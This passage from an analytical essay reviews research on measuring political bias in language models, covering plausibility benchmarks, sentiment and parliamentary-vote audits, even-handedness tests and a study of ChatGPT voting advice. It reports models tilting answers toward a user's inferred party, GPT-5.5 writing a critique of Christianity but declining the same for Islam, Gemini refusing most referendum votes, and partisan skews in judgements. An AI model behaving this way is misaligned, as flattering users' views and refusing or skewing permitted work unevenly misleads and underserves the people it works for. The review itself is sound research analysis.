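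The loss of size matters because many stereotypes exaggerate a real difference. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, use a measure from cognitive science for how strongly a trait $a$ distinguishes one group, $X^+$, from another, $X^-$:

$$\frac{P(a \mid X^+)}{P(a \mid X^-)}$$

About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Red hair seems typically Irish because it is more than five times as common among people of Irish descent, even though about 90% of them don't have it. Similarly, an accusation could be false of nearly all of one party's politicians and still be several times more likely to be true of them than of another party's.

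To test models for exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues used ten questions from a long-running US election survey. Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on a scale for each issue, and the models had to place each party. If $E$ is a group's real average and $E^B$ is the model's prediction, then for the group with the higher average

$$E^B(X^+) = E(X^+) + \gamma\,[E(X^+) - E(X^-)]$$

A positive $\gamma$ means that the model exaggerates a real difference. For example, if Republicans average 5 and Democrats 3, a model that places Republicans at 5.6 has a $\gamma$ of 0.3. Such a model is partly right and partly biased. The models' predictions often had a basis in fact, but the models exaggerated the parties' positions more than people did when making the same predictions. A choice between two sentences can't detect this exaggeration, because exaggerating a difference doesn't change which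 party ranks higher.

### When an ordering carries knowledge

A comparison can also reveal knowledge that a direct question would miss. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested this with eight parties in Japan and South Korea. The reference answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose trained coders record how much of each party's manifesto concerns each issue. Seven models had to name which of four parties put the most emphasis on an issue and which put the least. In separate prompts, the models rated one party at a time on a four-level scale from "not a stated priority" to "core priority".

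| Task | Models' accuracy | Best single fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party at the right level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models ordered the parties much better than a fixed answer would, but placed them worse. Even excluding cases where the model declined to answer, only about 26% of placements were right. The errors mostly overstated an issue's priority. Models rated an issue as a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when the true figure was 33.7%. When Attia and Chudziak put the correct levels in the prompt, placement accuracy rose to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale.

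Attia and Chudziak suggest that text about politics contains many comparisons and few measurements. A model may often read that one party cares more about welfare than another, but seldom what percentage of a manifesto concerns welfare. Similarly, a skew on corruption could reflect real knowledge of which party has more of it, even if the model doesn't know how common corruption is in either.

The analogy is limited because the study measured how much parties wrote about an issue, which can be checked against an independent record. No such record exists for "personal integrity", and many of the comparisons of it in models' training data come from political opponents. The models' accuracy also depended on real differences between the parties. On three issues where the parties differed little in emphasis, the models named the top party 34.2% of the time, which was not significantly better than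 the 25% expected by chance. Similarly, if no president did anything like the acts in AdverQA, models have no comparable ordering of presidents to learn.

### Truthfulness and political lean

If models lean left because they have learned more facts, training them on facts should increase the lean. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show this in reward models, which score possible answers while developers train a chatbot. The researchers trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, then used them to score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set, the left-wing statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size.

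Fulay and colleagues removed the few political examples they found in the training data, so those examples did not explain the result. Writing style did not explain most of it either, since a simple model that used only short word sequences showed a similar lean on just one of the four datasets. The lean also varied by topic, from strongly left-wing on labour unions to right-wing on taxes.

The experiment does not show that left-wing views are truer, because GPT-3.5 generated the political statements and many of them concerned values rather than facts. The largest model the researchers trained had only 6.9 billion parameters, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

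Later studies have separated facts from party labels more directly. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) attributed 552 fact-checked claims on politically neutral subjects to invented social media users labelled "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". They compared models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Post-training made Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B more suspicious of Republicans relative to Democrats, and had the opposite effect on OLMo-2 32B. The shifts were at most about three percentage points. All three models became better at telling true claims from false ones, so that improvement evidently doesn't require more suspicion of Republicans.

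Bias can also produce correct answers. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) first measured what models knew about the positions of four German parties by asking about each position directly six times. They then asked questions that took a false claim for granted, such as whether voters resented a position the party does not hold. GPT-4o tended to reject false claims about the far-right AfD more often than those about other parties, even when its direct answers showed little knowledge of the AfD's position. The rejections were correct, but knowledge doesn't explain why they were more frequent for the AfD. The party's controversial reputation might explain it, because when GPT-4o knew the positions well, it rejected false claims about the left-wing party Die Linke, which is also controversial, nearly as often as those about the AfD.

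### Designs that would separate the explanations

A political test could sort its topics before running any model: those with a public record, those on which people reasonably disagree, and those with no evidence for either name. A skew would then mean something different in each group. On the topics with a record, the researcher could score accuracy, provided that the facts favour and damage both parties:

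| | True of the Democrat | True of the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Won the Nobel Peace Prize (Obama) | Launched a global programme to treat HIV (Bush) |
| Damaging | Pardoned his own son (Biden) | Resigned during a scandal (Nixon) |

A model that answers all four kinds of question correctly can recognize credit and blame for both parties. If it still gives Democrats nearly all the praise on contested topics, that probably isn't because it doesn't know about Republicans' achievements.

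Dates provide another check. Trump's first indictment came in March 2023 and his second that June. A prompt could ask which sentence about "multiple legal indictments" made more sense in 2015 and which in 2024, with "neither" as an option. A model that follows the record should answer "neither" for 2015 and Trump for 2024. One that answers Trump for both years is probably relying on his reputation. Researchers could also compare two versions of a model, one trained on text from before the indictments and one on text from after. The newer version should choose Trump over Obama more often, but there is no reason to expect it to choose Bush over Obama more often.

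For contested topics, people from both parties could judge the same pairs. They may disagree, as in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), where Democrats' and Republicans' judgments of the same articles about political scandals differed by about one step on the rating scale. Suppose that Democratic judges choose the Democrat in 90% of the pairs that contain praise, and Republican judges do so in 15%. A model that chooses the Democrat in 93% would resemble the Democratic judges, while one at 50% would be near the midpoint between the two groups. If judges from both parties mostly choose the same name, the model's agreement with them is weaker evidence of partisanship, although both groups can be wrong.

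Using invented politicians with party labels would remove the effect of individual reputations. One prompt could compare "Daniel Harper, a Democratic senator" with "Mark Ellis, a Republican senator", and a second could swap the party labels. Potter and colleagues ran a simpler version in which they asked ten models to vote for an unnamed Democratic or Republican candidate. Nine strongly favoured the Democrat, while Gemini Pro 1.5 always chose the Republican. A party label alone can therefore produce a strong preference, at least when the question is about voting.

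Using the same design, with invented politicians, for plausibility questions would show how much of the benchmark's skew depends on Nixon, Bush and Trump. The answers could still reflect base rates for each party. A model that links an invented Democrat with "promotion of minority representation" may be drawing on party platforms. If it also links an invented Republican with "engagement in corruption and fraud", the researcher could compare that choice with conviction rates for officials of each party.

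## Whether the result holds in other tests and in ordinary use

A skew in a model's choices between sentences, whether it comes from knowledge or prejudice, matters to users mainly if it affects what the model does elsewhere. A model that links Republicans with scandal in this test might also summarize news about them more harshly, or it might treat both parties alike in everything it writes.

### What a trustworthy score requires

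*Reliability* is how consistently a test gives the same result when researchers repeat it under conditions that shouldn't matter. For the plausibility test, how much a model favours each side should stay about the same across repeated runs, both orders of the names, different wordings and a new set of topics. Kumar and colleagues ran every prompt three times, which checks only the repeated runs. Researchers could check the topics with little extra work by splitting them into two halves, each with the same number of positive and negative ones, and comparing the scores.

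*Agreement with other measures* means that tests built in different ways rank the same models or entities similarly. For example, a model that favours Obama over Nixon in sentence pairs should also favour Obama when it rates the tone of a news report.

The hardest requirement is that the score help predict how a model handles tasks people actually give it, such as writing summaries or giving voting advice.

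Low reliability makes the other two harder to show. If two tests have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$ between 0 and 1, then random error in the scores shrinks the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

With a true correlation of 0.7 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, researchers would on average measure only 0.44.

Another obstacle is that the benchmark has only six models. With so few, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Researchers would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The six models also all leaned the same way by similar amounts, so there is little variation in their scores to compare with results from another test.

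None of the studies below tested models with both the plausibility question and another measure. They show only whether names affect results on other tasks in the same direction, and whether political scores in general carry over from one task to another.

### Changing the name without forcing a comparison

In the 2025 sentiment study by Elbouanani and colleagues, each prompt named one politician. The study used 450 sentences from European news outlets, split evenly between positive, negative and neutral. One of the positive sentences credits a person of limited means with helping to solve a conflict, which is positive whoever the person is. The researchers left out sentences that a new name would make false, such as those that call the person the US president. They put each of 1,319 names into every sentence, which made 593,550 prompts for each combination of model and language.

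Their main measure was the entropy of the labels that a model gave to one sentence across all the names:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of names for which the model chose label $k$. If every name gets the same label, $H = 0$. If 90% of names get "positive" and 10% get "neutral", $H$ is about 0.47. Entropy measures how much the label varies with the name, but not which names the model favours, so a model that gave worse labels only to left-wing politicians could get the same score as one that did so only to right-wing politicians.

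Elbouanani and colleagues averaged the labels by political alignment to find the direction of the bias. Models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. This held in all six languages, though the differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The larger versions of Qwen and Llama had stronger biases than the smaller ones.

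In a follow-up closer to the benchmark's topics, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested 16 open models on 984 politicians, using tasks about leadership, policy intent and misconduct as well as sentiment. For each sentence, they subtracted the average score for all politicians from each politician's score and divided the result by the standard deviation, so 0 is average and positive scores are favourable.

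Politicians from the left to the centre averaged +0.040, while those on the right and far right averaged −0.052. Individual scores varied far more. Donald Trump had the lowest, −0.87, and Joe Biden had the third highest, +0.37. The gap between these two is about 13 times the gap between the two groups, so a test that includes both men will probably find a much larger partisan difference than one that uses ordinary legislators. Trump alone can't explain the benchmark's American result, in which every Republican president lost most of his comparisons, but the other presidents may also be unusual.

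The leadership task was a partial exception, since far-right politicians scored slightly higher on it than everyone else (0.017 against −0.003). If the plausibility test picks up the same associations, Republicans should do relatively better on topics such as "resilient and decisive" than on topics about honesty. Kumar and colleagues' unpublished results by topic could show whether they do.

GPT-5.1 wrote most of the sentences in the follow-up, so the researchers repeated the test with existing datasets of real text. For two versions of Llama-3-70B, politicians' and parties' scores on the two kinds of text correlated at between 0.86 and 0.98. Instruction-tuned models had smaller biases than models without instruction tuning, but in the same direction. Nobody appears to have checked the political sentence pairs against real text.

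#### Votes on other parties' motions

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models to vote for or against real motions: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They first gave each motion without a party's name, then attributed the same text to every party in that parliament. Their Entity Bias Index is the average change in support:

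$$\text{EBI}(x) = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R(x,i) - R(-,i)\big]$$

Here $R(x,i)$ is 1 if the model supports motion $i$ when it comes from party $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $R(-,i)$ is defined the same way for the motion with no party named. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions with no party named and 540 when they come from party $x$, the index is −6%.

When a model picks a Democrat over a Republican for praise in a sentence pair, the choice could reflect a bias for Democrats or a bias against Republicans. Chen and colleagues could separate the two because they also tested motions without a party name. They found that penalties for right-wing parties were stronger and more consistent than bonuses for left-wing ones. Most models were less likely to support a motion when it came from a party such as Vox in Spain or the PVV in the Netherlands. GPT-4o mini penalized right-wing parties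 strongly in all three countries.

Some models instead reacted in the same way to almost any party name. Mistral-7B became less supportive of nearly all Norwegian parties, and Llama2-7B became more supportive of every Spanish one. Comparing a pair of sentences would not reveal either pattern, because both sentences would gain or lose plausibility equally.

The four studies compare as follows:

| Study | Entities | What the model does | Entities at a disadvantage |
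|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 11 leaders and 5 parties | Picks one of two sentences | Republicans in the US; mixed in India |
| Elbouanani and colleagues, 2025 | 1,319 politicians | Labels the tone of a sentence | Right and far right |
| Elbouanani and colleagues, 2026 | 984 politicians | Four tasks, including misconduct | Right and far right, except on leadership |
| Chen and colleagues | 34 parties | Votes on a motion | Mostly right and far right |

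The lean against the right evidently does not come from forcing models to compare two sentences. Factual knowledge is also a weaker explanation in the sentiment study than in the plausibility test, because in the sentiment study the sentence itself determines the correct label.

But the studies agree only on the direction of the bias. They mostly tested small or open models, while the benchmark used large commercial ones, and no study gave the same model both kinds of task. The sizes of the effects also can't be compared directly, because a small but steady preference could produce both a 93% share of forced choices and a slight shift in sentiment.

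### Scores that depend on the instrument

Two tests of political opinion can give different results for the same models. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. Nine leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, based on a summary from the official booklet. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations, but left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused to vote 98% of the time.

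For each of the other eight models, Barmettler calculated the correlation between a party's left-to-right position and the model's agreement with it. A value of −1 means agreement falls steadily from left to right. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire but +0.34 on the referendums. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

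Barmettler's main explanation is that models become cautious when asked about a specific change to the law. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will seem to move away from them. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 referendums, rejecting 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. This shows a tendency to answer "no" rather than a political position, much as a model comparing two sentences may choose the one in a particular position regardless of its content.

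The contrast may have less to do with principles and practice than the paper's title suggests. The questionnaire also contains specific policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and uses a four-point scale instead of yes-or-no answers. Barmettler argues that the change of scale can't reverse the lean, but a different mix of proposals might.

Models further to the left on the questionnaire were also no more likely to vote with the left (correlation −0.25). But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.6, so a moderate link remains possible. Any link would also be hard to detect because the models' questionnaire positions were very similar. The change in the average is much stronger evidence that the choice of test affects the result.

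A model's answer on the same referendum could change with the language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the referendums, while Mistral did so on only 50%. A model's choice between the BJP and Congress might likewise differ between Hindi and English.

#### The person who seems to be asking

Political scores also depend on who the model infers is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, models' answers moved sharply to the right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had much less effect, raising the share of answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 10 to 17 percentage points. On a finer measure, which compares the full distribution of a model's answers with that of each party's voters, the shift to the right was about eight times the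 shift to the left.

The paper's explanation is that models already assume a left-leaning questioner, so a progressive introduction adds little information. When the user claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share changed by at most five points for any model. This small change fits the explanation, but it would also occur if models ignored the researcher's introduction.

As further evidence, the models that started furthest to the left moved furthest to the right for the Republican. The correlation was 0.80, but with only six models that falls just short of statistical significance. The correlation may also be partly automatic, because the change is calculated from the starting score.

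GPT-4o, which is also in the political benchmark, was the only one of the six models that stayed left of centre on the Political Compass Test when a conservative Republican was asking. Its score moved from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2. On the survey questions, however, it crossed the midpoint like the others.

### One-sided answers and short answers

In June 2026, the Washington Post published a test that asked popular chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The chatbots had to answer in at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side 43% of the time and both sides 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other chatbot, but its one-sided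 answers were more often left-leaning. Even Gab's conservative chatbot Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

A replication with two of the models removed the Post's instructions in stages, then removed some of the questions. The table shows the share of answers that gave only the left-leaning side:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
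| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, and only questions that divide the parties | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row reflects a change in the questions rather than in the models' behaviour. The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats supported the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans supported the right-leaning one. This excluded, for example, the question of whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Few Republicans favour conquest, so an answer that argues only against it is poor evidence of partisanship.

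The 0% also depends on how the replication defined a one-sided answer. Claude mentioned both sides every time, but it could still favour one. Two other language models scored the same answers more strictly, and rated 29.5% of Claude's answers and 72.6% of GPT-5.5's as showing at least some preference for the left.

A forced choice between two sentences is like an extreme word limit, because the model can answer only "1" or "2". Removing the 30-word limit more than halved Claude's one-sided answers, which means that much of the apparent bias came from a lack of room for the other side. A short answer may still be useful, because it shows which argument a model gives when it has space for only one. But it doesn't show how often the model would give users a one-sided answer without that limit.

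### Even-handedness in written answers

Developers have their own tests for longer answers. OpenAI says in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* that it built its test around realistic, open-ended conversations because that is how people use ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair takes opposing sides of the same issue, such as an essay in favour of Democratic health policy and one in favour of Republican health policy. A pair counts as even-handed if the model helps equally well with both requests, with similar depth and strength of evidence. The share of even-handed pairs was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick.

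Anthropic was evaluating its own products and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. It ran the Claude models with their usual background instructions, which ask for political balance, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without background instructions. As a check, it had GPT-5 grade some of the answers, and its grades for even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

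Graders can agree often and still apply different standards. In its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. One of the graders, GPT-5, sometimes approved a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, ran Anthropic's test on newer models and compared it with a stricter one of their own. They asked models to argue for and against 50 pairs of opposing subjects, including Obama and Reagan, and had another model check whether the two answers used the same tone and framing. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write the same kind of critique of Islam. The scores on the two tests were very different:

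| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Equal tone and framing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |

The drop from 90% to 38.0% shows that a model can help both sides and still write about them differently. It doesn't measure how much bias Anthropic's test misses, because the two percentages are on different scales. These four models rank in the same order on both tests, which suggests that the tests partly measure the same thing. Neither score shows which side a model favours.

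A model can do well on a test of even-handedness and still show a large skew in sentence pairs. The even-handedness test measures whether the model helps people argue for either side, while the sentence pairs measure which names it associates with praise and blame.

### Voting advice in users' own accounts

Most of these tests send questions to a model without any record of earlier conversations. In the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton recruited 160 people in five states and sent questions through the participants' ChatGPT accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports the preliminary results. Each account received every question four times, twice with memory of past conversations and twice without. Two language models, given no information about which answers used memory, rated the answers from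 −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

Some questions were direct requests for voting advice, such as which Senate candidate to choose if the cost of living matters most. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers. A benchmark that forces a choice gets a name nearly every time, so it is a poor guide to how often users will see a direct endorsement.

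Subtler slant was more common. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or less than 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Some changes were larger. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 without memory, but with memory on got one rated −3 that recommended voting for the Democratic candidate.

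The reported effects are differences between answers with and without memory, so any lean that ChatGPT shows to everyone cancels out. The study therefore can't confirm or rule out a general preference for Democrats like the one in the sentence pairs. Explicit recommendations are so rare in the study that such a preference would have to appear mainly in emphasis. The study also shows that a single score for ChatGPT would miss differences between users.

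### Whether a forced choice reveals what polished answers hide

A defender of the plausibility test could reply that developers train models to make few endorsements and write balanced essays. A model may have learned to present both sides while still associating one party with scandal. If so, the association could still affect tasks where nobody thinks to check for balance, such as choosing which details of a news story to keep. Asking the model to choose between two sentences might be the easiest way to detect the association, because the model can't respond by presenting both sides.

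*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) provides some support for this argument. The researchers described a decision, such as evacuating before a flood, and asked models which kind of person had most likely made it. The choices were genders, ethnic groups or political ideologies, along with "unknown". GPT-4o showed a significant bias in only 1 of 12 combinations of group and scenario. The researchers then had it invent characters from each group and make the decision as each character. These decisions differed significantly between groups in 11 of the 12 combinations. For example, 198 of the 200 conservative characters chose to train as plumbers rather than astronauts, while 124 of the 200 liberal characters chose to train as astronauts.

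GPT-3, the oldest model in the study, showed the opposite pattern. It was biased in all 12 combinations when asked directly but in only two when it acted as a character. Developers apparently taught the newer models to avoid stereotypes in direct answers without removing them elsewhere.

The study is only a partial analogy. Its direct question offered "unknown" as an answer, and the researchers excluded those answers when calculating bias, whereas the plausibility test pushes the model to name someone. GPT-4o also wrote the characters' descriptions itself, including how each would probably behave, so it could have introduced a stereotype before making any decision. Portraying conservatives as future plumbers is also different from treating a conservative politician unfairly. The models are also old by now.

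Phan and colleagues offer more direct evidence that written answers and forced choices are connected. They trained the small open model Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts to treat opposing political subjects alike in its writing, and its score for equal tone and framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. They then tested it on a kind of forced choice it had not trained on, trade-offs between the lives of people from different groups. Its choices were more equal across races, religions, political orientations and public figures than before the training. But the training may have changed the writing and the choices separately, so this result from one model doesn't show that the forced choices could have predicted the slant in the writing.

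To confirm the defence, a study would have to give the same models both tasks. It could first use sentence pairs to measure how strongly each model links each president with each topic. Each model would then write news summaries from identical invented notes, with only the president's name changed, and judges who couldn't see the name would rate how damaging each summary was. If the defence is right, the summaries should be harshest for the combinations of president and topic where the model's choices between sentences were most lopsided. Comparing topics and presidents within each model would also avoid relying on a handful of models that all lean the same way.

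The plausibility test adds something only if a model's forced choices predict more about its writing than simpler information does. Trump's low sentiment scores already suggest that many models will write about him less favourably than about Biden. The test would also need to predict more specific differences, for instance that a model will be harsher about Bush's competence than about his honesty.

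A researcher could also train the skew out of a model's sentence choices and check whether its summaries change. If they don't, the training may have changed only how the model answers this kind of question. If the summaries were already the same for every name before the training, the association would have no visible effect on that task. It could still matter when an AI agent makes a similar choice, such as which of two allegations to investigate first.
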